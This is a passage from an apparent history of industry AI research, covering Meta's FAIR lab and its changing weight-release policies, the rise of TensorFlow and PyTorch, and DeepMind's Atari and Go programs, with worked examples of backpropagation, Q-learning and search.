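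Hiring within LeCun's limit of one or two people could affect a machine learning group much more than its department as a whole. If two professors in a department of 40 move to one day a week, the department loses the equivalent of 1.6 posts, or 4 percent of its teaching staff. If both belong to a machine learning group of eight, that group loses 20 percent, just when students most want to join it. Facebook was also only one of several companies hiring from the same departments, so its limit did not protect them from the combined effect.

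The best defense of splitting professors' time between Facebook and their universities is that they might otherwise have left academia altogether. LeCun said he would have stayed at NYU full-time, but others were less attached to their universities and had very large offers. A part-time professor still supervises students and can bring them into projects that no university could pay for. RoBERTa, the improved version of BERT that Facebook published in 2019, came out of its collaboration with the University of Washington, and Zettlemoyer co-wrote the paper.

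The objection about independence is harder to answer. A professor who gets most of their salary from Facebook has a strong reason to avoid questions that would embarrass the company, and nobody can count the studies that professors chose not to do. Erik Meijer, a former Meta researcher whose team the company laid off in 2022, told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money without conditions. This would leave professors freer, but it would not give them a company's computers or data. Dual posts probably helped their holders' research but took some teaching away from their departments. Money for new permanent posts would have been the obvious way to compensate those departments.

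### Llama and the decline of FAIR

By 2022 Meta had moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. ChatGPT then made language models a priority for the whole company. FAIR responded quickly with Llama in February 2023. Its largest version had 65 billion weights, and a version with 13 billion beat OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on most tests. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. Within about a week, somebody leaked them to the public.

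Academics now had a language model they could inspect and modify. In March 2023 a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest Llama on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with one of OpenAI's models, and got a passable chatbot for less than $600. Llama 2 followed in July. Meta let businesses use it too, except those whose services already had more than 700 million monthly users, which excluded its largest rivals. Meta did not release the training text for Llama 2 or describe it in much detail. Such models are usually called open-weight, because outsiders can run and adapt them but cannot repeat the training.

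FAIR declined despite the success of Llama, which it had created. More than half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors left within six months, some after a dispute with another Meta team over computing resources. In January 2024, Meta put FAIR in the same group as its generative AI product team, which took over Llama after the second version. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams, but Meta would neither confirm nor deny this.

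Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, announced her departure in April 2025, a few days before Meta released Llama 4 to a poor reception. LeCun denied that this was the death of FAIR and called it "more like a new beginning", in which the lab could return to long-term research. Zuckerberg meanwhile spent heavily on recruiting for a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Tom's Hardware reported that, under its structure, LeCun's lab answered to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI.

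The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* relays a report by The Information that FAIR's projects now needed a stricter internal review before release. Six anonymous sources familiar with the matter described the change, and some employees felt it limited their scientific freedom. LeCun reportedly considered stepping down in September, partly over the appointment of another chief scientist. Meta's rules are not public, and it is unclear how many papers the review delayed or stopped.

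In October 2025 Wang cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025). That was roughly one in six, and just under 3,000 people remained. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, the new group training Meta's next large models, which was still hiring. On 19 November LeCun told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of that company, AMI Labs, and a professor at NYU.

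FAIR still publishes papers, code and models, including V-JEPA 2, which learns from video to predict what will happen next and can use those predictions to control a robot arm. But it no longer makes Meta's main language models, and its director no longer sets the terms on which the company publishes them. In 2026, AI Engineer, a site for software developers, listed Rob Fergus as the head of FAIR's long-term research. Fergus is an NYU computer scientist who helped LeCun start the lab.

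### Meta's return to open weights

Muse Spark, Meta's first major model after the reorganisation, was released in April 2026 as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. The table shows how often Meta has changed its release terms.

| Date | Model | Who could get the weights |
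|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Almost anyone, including most businesses |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone, for any purpose |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with limits on free commercial use |

Muse Glimmer is a small model that can run on a laptop. It has 30 billion weights (Thurrott, *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*). Meta trained it to imitate the larger Muse Spark and released it under the Apache licence. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States should help its own open models compete instead of restricting access to foreign ones. Nolan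 suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two months later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The model has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. At one byte per weight, it needs about 816 gigabytes of memory. Meta recommends running it on two high-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). A well-funded university group can afford these computers, but few students can.

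Three days before that release, Meta had announced its most capable models so far in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), without releasing their weights. Meta now releases a model's weights once it has a better model to keep to itself. This policy is much narrower than FAIR's, but understandable. LeCun could dismiss the risk of helping competitors in 2020 because Facebook used its research in its services. By 2026 the model was the product, and a competitor could offer it to the public the day after Meta released the weights.

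### The Chinese labs

Meta limits its claim to having the best American open-weight model, since the strongest ones come from China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traced this shift with a composite score from four benchmarks. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, scored 86. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Other Chinese companies followed. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a survey of models released in early 2026, includes Alibaba, MiniMax and Ant Group. That July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per weight, it would not fit on Meta's two recommended computers.

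These releases keep outsiders fairly close to the leading companies. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Several Chinese labs also publish long technical reports. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes the network's design, the training procedure and the number of chips. Training took 2.788 million processor-hours, which the report estimates would cost $5.576 million at two dollars an hour. DeepSeek said this figure covered only the final training, not earlier research or failed experiments, but many newspapers left that out. Like Meta, DeepSeek did not publish the training text. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has been more open than either. It published the training text, code and intermediate versions of the weights for its OLMo models, first released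 in 2024, though these models were much weaker.

In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave reasons for openness much like LeCun's. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving technology, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that openness helps a company attract them. Commercial motives probably matter too. Alibaba's main AI business is renting out computers, and free models give customers a reason to rent them, though it has kept some of its largest models closed. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run its weights on their own machines. A lab that is short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, can reach users worldwide without running the models for all of them itself.

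## TensorFlow and PyTorch: research software given away, from 2015

A framework is a software library for building and training neural networks. By 2019 most machine learning researchers used one of two free frameworks: TensorFlow, which Google released in November 2015, or PyTorch, which Facebook released in January 2017. A trained model such as BERT saved other groups the cost of one training run, whereas a framework saved them work on every network they built, including designs that neither company had thought of.

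### How a framework works out the corrections

Training shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The program finds that direction from the derivative, which is how fast the error changes when that weight changes slightly and the others stay the same.

A tiny model might predict p = w × x + b, where w and b are the adjustable numbers. The input x is 3 and the correct answer is 10. If w starts at 2 and b at 1, the prediction is 7. The error is the square of the difference, or 9. A framework records each step of this calculation and then works backwards through the record.

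| Step | Result | Change in error per unit of change in this result |
|---|---|---|
| a = w × x | 6 | −6 |
| p = a + b | 7 | −6 |
| d = p − 10 | −3 | −6 |
| E = d² | 9 | 1 |

The calculation in the last column starts at the bottom. The derivative of d² is 2d, which is −6 here. Adding b and subtracting 10 don't alter the size of a change, so the derivatives for p and a are also −6. Raising w by a small amount raises a by three times as much, because x is 3, so the derivative for w is −6 × 3 = −18. For b it is −6. Both are negative, so raising w and b will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2.18 and b becomes 1.06. The new prediction is 7.60, and the error falls from 9 to 5.76.

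Programmers call this procedure reverse-mode automatic differentiation, or backpropagation when they apply it to neural networks. It is popular because one backward pass gives the derivatives for every weight and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. The smaller BERT model has 110 million weights, so changing each one slightly and rerunning the network to measure the change in error would take 110 million runs for a single correction.

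Without a framework, researchers derived these formulas on paper and programmed them by hand. They had to start again whenever they changed the network's design, and a wrong sign could spoil the training without producing an error message. They also needed separate code for graphics processors, which Toronto's speech researchers had been lucky to get from a fellow student.

### Theano, Torch and Caffe

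Academics built the first widely used frameworks. Ronan Collobert, Samy Bengio and Johnny Mariéthoz wrote Torch at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, and described it in a 2002 report. Idiap's *PyTorch becomes part of the Linux Foundation* recounts the institute's role. Researchers at New York University helped develop later versions of Torch, and Facebook and Twitter later used it. At the University of Montreal, Yoshua Bengio's group developed Theano, which took formulas written in the programming language Python, worked out their derivatives and turned both into fast code for a graphics processor. Yangqing Jia, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote Caffe, mainly for images. Microsoft released ResNet's weights in Caffe's format.

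These tools worked, but few people maintained them. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, described them in *The Search Giant Is Making Its AI Open Source* (2015) as "things by three academics and a grad student". Universities rarely reward researchers for fixing other people's installation problems, and the best developers had attractive offers elsewhere. Jia and Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on Theano as a student in Montreal, both went to Google and helped write TensorFlow's first technical description.

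### TensorFlow's release

Google had used its own system, DistBelief, since 2011. It could spread the training of one network over thousands of processor cores, and Google used it for speech recognition and image search. Dean and Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, acknowledged that DistBelief handled little except neural networks, was difficult to configure, and depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that researchers could hardly share their code with anyone outside.

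Google replaced DistBelief with TensorFlow, which it published on 9 November 2015 under the Apache licence, as it had word2vec. Jeff Dean and Rajat Monga, who led the project, reported that TensorFlow was twice as fast as DistBelief on some tests, and promised that Google's researchers would share TensorFlow versions of their published ideas. More than 50 Google products already used it. The same program could run on a phone, a desktop computer or a large cluster. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) explained in *TensorFlow* that this included clusters built from Google's own TPU chips. At first, Google released only a version for a single machine to outsiders, but it released the version for many machines in April 2016.

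On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, about 3,000 people bookmarked TensorFlow on the first day. By July 2016 the number was 27,873, according to Macau Daily Times' *Google sprints ahead in AI building blocks, leaving rivals wary* (2016), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Theano and Torch each had less than a fifth of that. Microsoft and Amazon released their own frameworks in the first half of 2016, with much less success.

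### Google's reasons

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, hoped that releasing TensorFlow would help people exchange ideas faster, "through working code rather than just research papers" (The Christian Science Monitor, *How TensorFlow, which Google just made free, teaches computers to think*). He hoped this would speed up research and improve technology for everyone. Greg Corrado, who had also supported the release of word2vec, said Google wanted a tool that everyone could standardise on.

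Others emphasised what Google stood to gain. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called the release "part of a platform ploy" to attract developers and recruits, as Wired Campus' *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research* reported. Manning liked TensorFlow enough to start teaching with it, but he too pointed out that Google would benefit from doctoral students who already liked its tools. A new employee who had used TensorFlow for years could start work almost at once. Google could also see who wrote the best improvements and try to hire them.

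Reza Zadeh, a former Google employee who ran a start-up, suggested that Google had learned from a mistake. In the 2000s it published papers about its systems for storing and analysing enormous amounts of data, but kept the code to itself. People at Yahoo used the papers to build Hadoop, a free imitation, and other companies built businesses on it. Google had no control over the version that everyone used. By releasing TensorFlow's code, it could at least make sure that the standard version was its own.

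Google's largest potential reward was in cloud computing. It planned to charge customers to run TensorFlow in its data centres, and from 2018 it also rented out its TPU chips, which customers could at first program only with TensorFlow. The free framework, like BERT, was thus a complement to the computers Google rented out. But TensorFlow also ran well on machines rented from Amazon or Microsoft, and despite the framework's popularity, Google's cloud business remained smaller than either of theirs.

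Langenkamp and Yue (2022) studied such motives more systematically in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, using case studies and interviews with 23 people. In a summary of the research, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell list three reasons why large companies pay for free machine learning software: it helps them hire, it gives them indirect control over what others build, and it makes their existing products more valuable. The control comes mostly from small technical choices, such as which chips a framework supports well. They also found several people who started as users, became major contributors and then got a job at the company behind the project. These findings are good evidence that the benefits exist, but weaker evidence of why Google released TensorFlow, since it may not have had those benefits in mind at the time.

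### PyTorch and the line-by-line approach

Google's lead worried other companies. Soumith Chintala, a Facebook researcher who helped run Torch, told Bloomberg in 2016 that some were sceptical of relying on software backed by another large company. If Google changed TensorFlow to suit itself, they would have to maintain their own copy at great expense. Clément Farabet of Twitter wanted to keep Torch going as a "strong counterpoint". But Torch had a serious handicap because its users had to write in Lua, a language few scientists knew, while most of the other tools they needed were in Python.

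Chintala and his colleagues at Facebook AI Research therefore built a successor for Python, PyTorch, and released it in January 2017, also under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues later described the design in *PyTorch* (2019). The paper's 21 authors included people at Google, Nvidia, Twitter and Oxford, and the first author, Adam Paszke, was at the University of Warsaw.

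PyTorch differed from TensorFlow mainly in when it ran the calculation. In early TensorFlow, a researcher first described the whole calculation as a graph, a diagram of operations with numbers flowing between them. A separate command then sent data through the finished graph. In the example above, printing p after writing p = w × x + b gave a description of a place in the graph. In PyTorch, each line runs as soon as the computer reaches it, so printing p gives 7. PyTorch records the steps as they happen and uses that record for the backward pass.

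With a graph, the computer can examine the entire calculation before starting, rearrange it to save time or memory, divide it among many machines, and later run it on a phone that has no Python. But a mistake in a graph often shows up only when the data goes through, far from the line that caused it. Loops and conditions also need special graph versions, which is particularly awkward when the shape of the network depends on the data. Some language researchers, for example, used networks that follow the grammatical structure of each sentence. In PyTorch they could write this as an ordinary Python loop.

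Several of Langenkamp and Yue's interviewees moved to PyTorch because, as beginners, they had found TensorFlow's graphs counter-intuitive. Researchers spend much of their time on programs that don't work yet, so they benefit more than most from being able to stop at any line and look at the numbers.

PyTorch runs programs line by line in Python, which is slow. Paszke and colleagues avoided most of the delay by having Python only queue the work, while the graphics processor did the arithmetic. In a test with a 50-layer ResNet, the graphics processor took about three times as long to do each piece of work as Python took to queue it, so the processor never had to wait. Across six networks, PyTorch was always within 17 percent of the fastest framework. It trained the ResNet on 212 pictures per second, against 200 for TensorFlow and 219 for Chainer. PyTorch's own developers ran the comparison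 on a single graphics card, so it doesn't settle which framework was best for a large cluster, but it does show that a typical academic gave up very little speed by using PyTorch.

Others had developed the line-by-line approach before Facebook. Paszke and colleagues credit Chainer, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, and DyNet, whose developers included researchers at Carnegie Mellon. Autograd, a project at Harvard, had popularized automatic derivatives for ordinary Python code. Facebook combined these ideas in a fast, well-supported program, much as Google had done with word vectors.

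### How researchers switched

In 2019 Horace He, a student at Cornell, searched papers from the leading conferences for mentions of TensorFlow and PyTorch. He left out papers that named both and papers with authors at Google or Facebook. The table shows PyTorch's share of the papers that named one of the two, based on his counts in The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*.

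| Conference | Main subject | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Images | 41% | 69% |
| NAACL | Language | 26% | 76% |
| ACL | Language | 43% | 76% |
| ICLR | Machine learning in general | 31% | 57% |
| ICML | Machine learning in general | 37% | 57% |

He had been an intern on the PyTorch team that summer, but his method was public and excluded the two companies' own papers. His conclusion that researchers were abandoning TensorFlow "in droves" is stronger than the figures support. At CVPR, papers naming only PyTorch rose from 82 to 280, but those naming only TensorFlow also rose, from 116 to 125. NAACL was the only one of the five conferences where those TensorFlow papers fell by a large amount, from 34 to 21. Many of PyTorch's new users may never have used TensorFlow.

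The switch to PyTorch was less advanced outside the top conferences. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* found that each framework was mentioned in about 1,800 arXiv papers in the first half of 2019, although PyTorch's count had nearly tripled in a year. Most companies stayed with TensorFlow at that time because it was better suited to phones and to services with millions of users.

Each framework then adopted the other's main strength. PyTorch added a way to turn a finished program into a graph, and in 2019 TensorFlow 2.0 made running programs line by line the default. Researchers still did not return to TensorFlow because, as Horace He had predicted, they wanted to use the framework that their collaborators and most published code used. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell cite figures from Facebook's Papers With Code site for June 2022, when 62 percent of the publicly available programs that accompanied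 papers used PyTorch, 7 percent TensorFlow and 1 percent JAX, a newer framework from Google. They suspected that the JAX figure understated its growing importance, since DeepMind had adopted it.

Meta said in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (September 2022) that more than 80 percent of researchers who submit work to major conferences used PyTorch. Meta did not explain how it arrived at this number, but the number is consistent with the Papers With Code figures, in which PyTorch led TensorFlow by about nine to one.

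Company frameworks replaced the university ones. In 2016 several companies that did not want to depend on Google asked Theano's developers how they could support the project. But in September 2017 Bengio announced that his group would stop developing it after one last major version, because companies now offered strong alternatives. Torch's developers moved to PyTorch. Facebook, which Jia had joined in 2016, built a successor to Caffe and merged it into PyTorch in 2018. Even Preferred Networks gave up its own framework, Chainer, for PyTorch at the end of 2019.

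Ending Theano was probably the right decision for Bengio's students, who could spend the time on research instead. But universities lost influence, since from then on companies employed most of the people who decided how the field's basic tools would work.

### What changed for academics

The most immediate benefit was that researchers could reuse one another's work. A paper leaves out hundreds of small decisions, and groups that wanted to repeat an experiment used to spend weeks guessing them. With a shared framework, they could download the original program, run it and change one thing at a time. When a company was slow to publish its code, outsiders could also write their own version, as Matterport did when it implemented Mask R-CNN in TensorFlow.

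Reviewers and conference organisers came to expect researchers to share their code, partly because frameworks had made sharing easier and partly because many researchers were worried about results that nobody could reproduce. In 2019 NeurIPS began asking for the code behind accepted papers, under a programme led by Joelle Pineau, then at Facebook and McGill University. Providing code was voluntary, but about three quarters of accepted papers came with it. Even with working code, outsiders could not repeat experiments that used private data, such as Google's JFT-300M image dataset.

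The frameworks also let students start sooner. Manning had decided to use TensorFlow in his Stanford course after only a few weeks with it. Students no longer had to work out derivatives or program a graphics processor before trying an idea, and a simple image network took a few dozen lines of Python. This must have helped the field absorb the many people who wanted to join it after 2015, though nobody has measured by how much. AlexNet's success had already attracted many people before either company released a framework.

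Frameworks also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Both TensorFlow and PyTorch pass most of the heavy arithmetic to libraries that chip makers have written and tuned for common operations. An unusual design may run very slowly just because nobody has written fast code for it, and a researcher who tries it might well conclude that the idea is bad. Horace He gives the example of capsule networks, which Hinton worked on, and cites a paper reporting that existing versions ran about a hundred times slower on graphics processors than they could have.

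Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell extend this argument to deep learning as a whole. They compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the leading free program for automated planning, a branch of AI in which a computer searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. PyTorch's users could find the answer to almost any problem with one web search, whereas even installing Fast Downward took some technical knowledge. In their view, this kind of support has made deep learning more dominant than its scientific merits alone would justify. Better support could plausibly sway a student choosing a thesis topic, but it cannot be the main reason for deep learning's success, because neural networks had already outperformed other methods in speech and image recognition with much poorer software.

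### Who controls the software

Academics now depended on maintainers paid by companies. When TensorFlow was released, Gary Bradski, who led the free image library OpenCV, warned that its future would depend on who controlled the updates. Google kept control and changed the recommended way of building a network several times in four years. Much code written for the first version had to be rewritten for the second. A company can also shut down a service that researchers use, as Meta did in 2025 when it closed Papers With Code, where they had for years found code and compared results.

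In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue more broadly that some large technology companies use openness to strengthen their position, because it lets them set the standards and benefit from outside contributors' unpaid work. They also argue that open software cannot make the field competitive by itself, because it does not give outsiders the computers needed to build large AI systems from scratch.

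The point about standards fits TensorFlow and PyTorch well. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Zuckerberg on how valuable the industry's standardisation on PyTorch has been for Meta, because it makes outside work easier to combine with Meta's own systems. The complaint about unpaid work is less convincing here, since Meta said in 2022 that it had committed hundreds of engineers to PyTorch, and academics got the result for free. The argument about computers is correct for the very large models that Widder and colleagues mainly discuss, but it applies less to the 2010s, when a student with one graphics card could still do publishable research.

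As a remedy, Bengio had suggested in 2016 that Google give TensorFlow to a neutral organisation, but Google declined. Meta did this with PyTorch in September 2022, transferring it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many widely used free programs. The Linux Foundation (2022) named AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founding members. By then over 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch. The new foundation's board took over business matters such as marketing, conferences and training, while the existing maintainers kept control of the code.

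Meta gave up less than it may seem, since many of those maintainers were its own employees. But the transfer reassured some of Meta's competitors by making it harder for Meta to use PyTorch against them. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied who contributed to PyTorch before and after the change. According to Osborne's summary of their findings, chip makers contributed more and Meta contributed less, so there was no overall increase. Chip makers had the most to fear from Meta's control, because a company such as AMD has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its processors, and that work could lose its value if a rival's employees changed the design.

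The foundation has since taken on other projects and now has six, according to Futurum Group's *Can PyTorch Foundation’s Multi-Project Strategy Reinvent Open Source AI?* Its structure does more to protect companies from one another than to protect academics from them. All six founding members were businesses that sold chips, rented out computers or built AI products. The licence protects researchers better, because anyone could copy the last good version and develop it separately if the maintainers took PyTorch in a direction that academics could not accept. They would then need to find people to maintain it, a problem Theano's developers also had.

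## DeepMind: Atari, Go and publication in Nature, from 2013

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind as a London start-up in 2010. It specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring instead of from labelled examples. In December 2013 its researchers presented a game-playing program at a NIPS workshop, and Google bought the company the following month. DeepMind then published its most famous results in *Nature*, a journal that scientists in every discipline read. The company described its methods there in detail but did not release code or trained weights for its Go programs.

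### Learning from the score

A program that learns to recognise images has the right answer for every picture. A program that learns to play a game has only the score, and points may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handled this with Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had developed at Cambridge in the late 1980s. The program estimates a value, Q, for each action a in each situation s. Q stands for all the points the program can expect from then on, with later points counting for less. After each action, the program works out a target for its estimate:

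y = r + γ × (highest Q in the new situation)

Here r is the number of points the action has just earned, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of later points. The program then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target, with a step size α:

new Q = old Q + α × (y − old Q)

In the game Breakout, the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the program's estimate for moving left is 2.0. It moves left, the ball knocks out a brick worth 1 point, and the best action on the new screen has an estimate of 3.0. If γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. If the ball had hit nothing, the target would still have been 2.7, because the move led to a promising screen. Over many games, these updates raise the estimates for the earlier moves that made a point possible.

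An Atari game has too many possible screens to list their values in a table, so DeepMind used a neural network to estimate the values. The network received the last four frames as small greyscale images and produced one value for each joystick action. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target.

Most researchers had avoided this combination because the estimates could diverge. Successive frames look almost the same, and the program's choices determine which frames come next. If it starts moving mostly left, it soon trains on little except the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept the last million frames in memory and trained the network on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay that was also about twenty years old.

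The table shows average scores for the seven games in the paper. The human scores come from an expert who had played each game for about two hours.

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
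| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program did worst at games that require long-term plans. It used the same network and settings for every game, with one exception. To save time, it normally chose a new action only on every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so in that game it chose one on every third frame.

The Atari test came from academics at the University of Alberta, who had built the Arcade Learning Environment, free software that lets a program play the old games and read their scores. An earlier success with game-playing networks came from a company, IBM, where Gerald Tesauro had trained one in the early 1990s to play backgammon about as well as the best people. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go went badly.

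### The purchase and the *Nature* paper

Google reportedly paid between 400 and 600 million dollars for DeepMind. The Atari paper probably did not decide the sale, since it had been public for only about a month and Google had presumably seen more of DeepMind's work than the paper contained. But it showed other researchers why Google would pay so much for a company with no products.

An extended version appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. In *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind reported that the program, now called DQN, beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games. In more than half of the games, it reached over 75 percent of the level of a professional games tester. The percentage sets random play at 0 and the tester at 100:

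100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

By this formula, the 2013 program reached about 560 percent of the human level in Breakout, where random play scores 1.2, and about 6 percent in Seaquest, where random play scores 110. An average of such different percentages would mean very little, so DeepMind was right to count games instead. But 75 percent is a generous threshold for a paper with "human-level control" in its title. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, DQN scored nothing. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a standard set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

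DeepMind released the *Nature* version's code for non-commercial use. Anyone with a graphics processor and enough time could train the program, which is one reason so many academics began to work on Atari games.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Chess programs had long beaten the best human players by searching many moves ahead and using hand-written rules to judge positions. Nobody had managed to write good enough rules for Go.

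*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described AlphaGo, which combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network suggested likely moves, the value network estimated who would win from a given position, and the search used both to look ahead. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. DeepMind then trained the value network on games from this self-play.

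The search examines one line of play at a time and has to decide which move to look at next. Later programs of this family give each move a priority:

priority = V + c × P × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

V is the average estimated result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1.1 and the search has made 100 visits, 90 to move A and 10 to move B. Move A has V = 0.60 and P = 0.6, so its priority is 0.60 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10 / 91 = 0.67. Move B has V = 0.50 and P = 0.4, so its priority is 0.50 + 1.1 × 0.4 × 10 / 11 = 0.90. The search visits B next, even though A seems better, because B has had few visits. As B gets more visits, its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to A unless B has turned out well. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

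AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. According to bit-tech, the version that beat Fan used 176 graphics processors, and the one that beat Lee used 48 of Google's TPU chips.

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It played against itself, using a search to choose moves, and trained its network to predict the winner and to imitate the search's choices, which were usually better than the network's own. The improved network then made the next search stronger. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It needed only four TPUs to play, though far more to train. Two months later DeepMind showed with AlphaZero that the same method worked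 for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### Rebuilding the method

DeepMind's papers gave outsiders the network design and training procedure but left out some details they needed. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, found that the papers omitted the constant c in the formula above, the number of chips that generated AlphaGo Zero's practice games, and the number of past games AlphaZero kept for training. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, write that DeepMind also withheld the network's architecture. This appears to be wrong, since Tian and colleagues took the number and size of its layers from DeepMind's papers. The network was a ResNet, the design Microsoft had published in 2015.

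The greatest obstacle was computing power, but Tian and colleagues worked at Facebook, which could spare 2,000 graphics processors. Their program, ELF OpenGo, surpassed the best human players after nine days of training. An earlier version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had unlimited time to think. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) first reported a 200–0 record against Leela Zero, the best free program at the time. Facebook corrected the record to 198–2 the next day, because an error in the test had given Leela Zero less time to choose its moves. Leela Zero's developers had been able to find the error because both programs were public.

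Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, started Leela Zero soon after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that training such a network on one ordinary computer would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to lend their graphics cards. A sister project, Leela Chess Zero, did the same for chess. According to Tanksley and Wunsch, its volunteers' computers played practice games and sent them to a central server, which trained a new network and distributed it if it beat the old one. The chess program beat a grandmaster in April 2018 and won a cup for chess programs the following February.

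In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street compared the computing power used in these efforts with that used for his own program, KataGo. One GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. A TPU is a different kind of chip, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others.

| Program | Who trained it | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
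| AlphaZero (Go) | DeepMind | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | Wu | 1.4 GPU-years |

At an assumed two dollars per processor-hour, training ELF OpenGo would cost about 1.3 million dollars and training KataGo about 25,000. A university group could pay for KataGo's training but hardly for ELF OpenGo's. Wu saved most of the computing with better training methods. For example, KataGo searched thoroughly on only about a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, so it could play more practice games in the same time. It also learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, which helped it identify where a lost game had gone wrong. Wu made these gains within two years of DeepMind's papers, at no expense to DeepMind.

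Publication without code therefore delayed outsiders but did not stop them, though they had to repeat much of DeepMind's work. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not repeat its training run even with the code, so it also released 20 million practice games and 1,500 intermediate versions of the network. This let academics study how the program had learned without training it themselves. An official of the Korean Go association told Facebook that almost every competitive professional in the country was using ELF OpenGo to analyse games.

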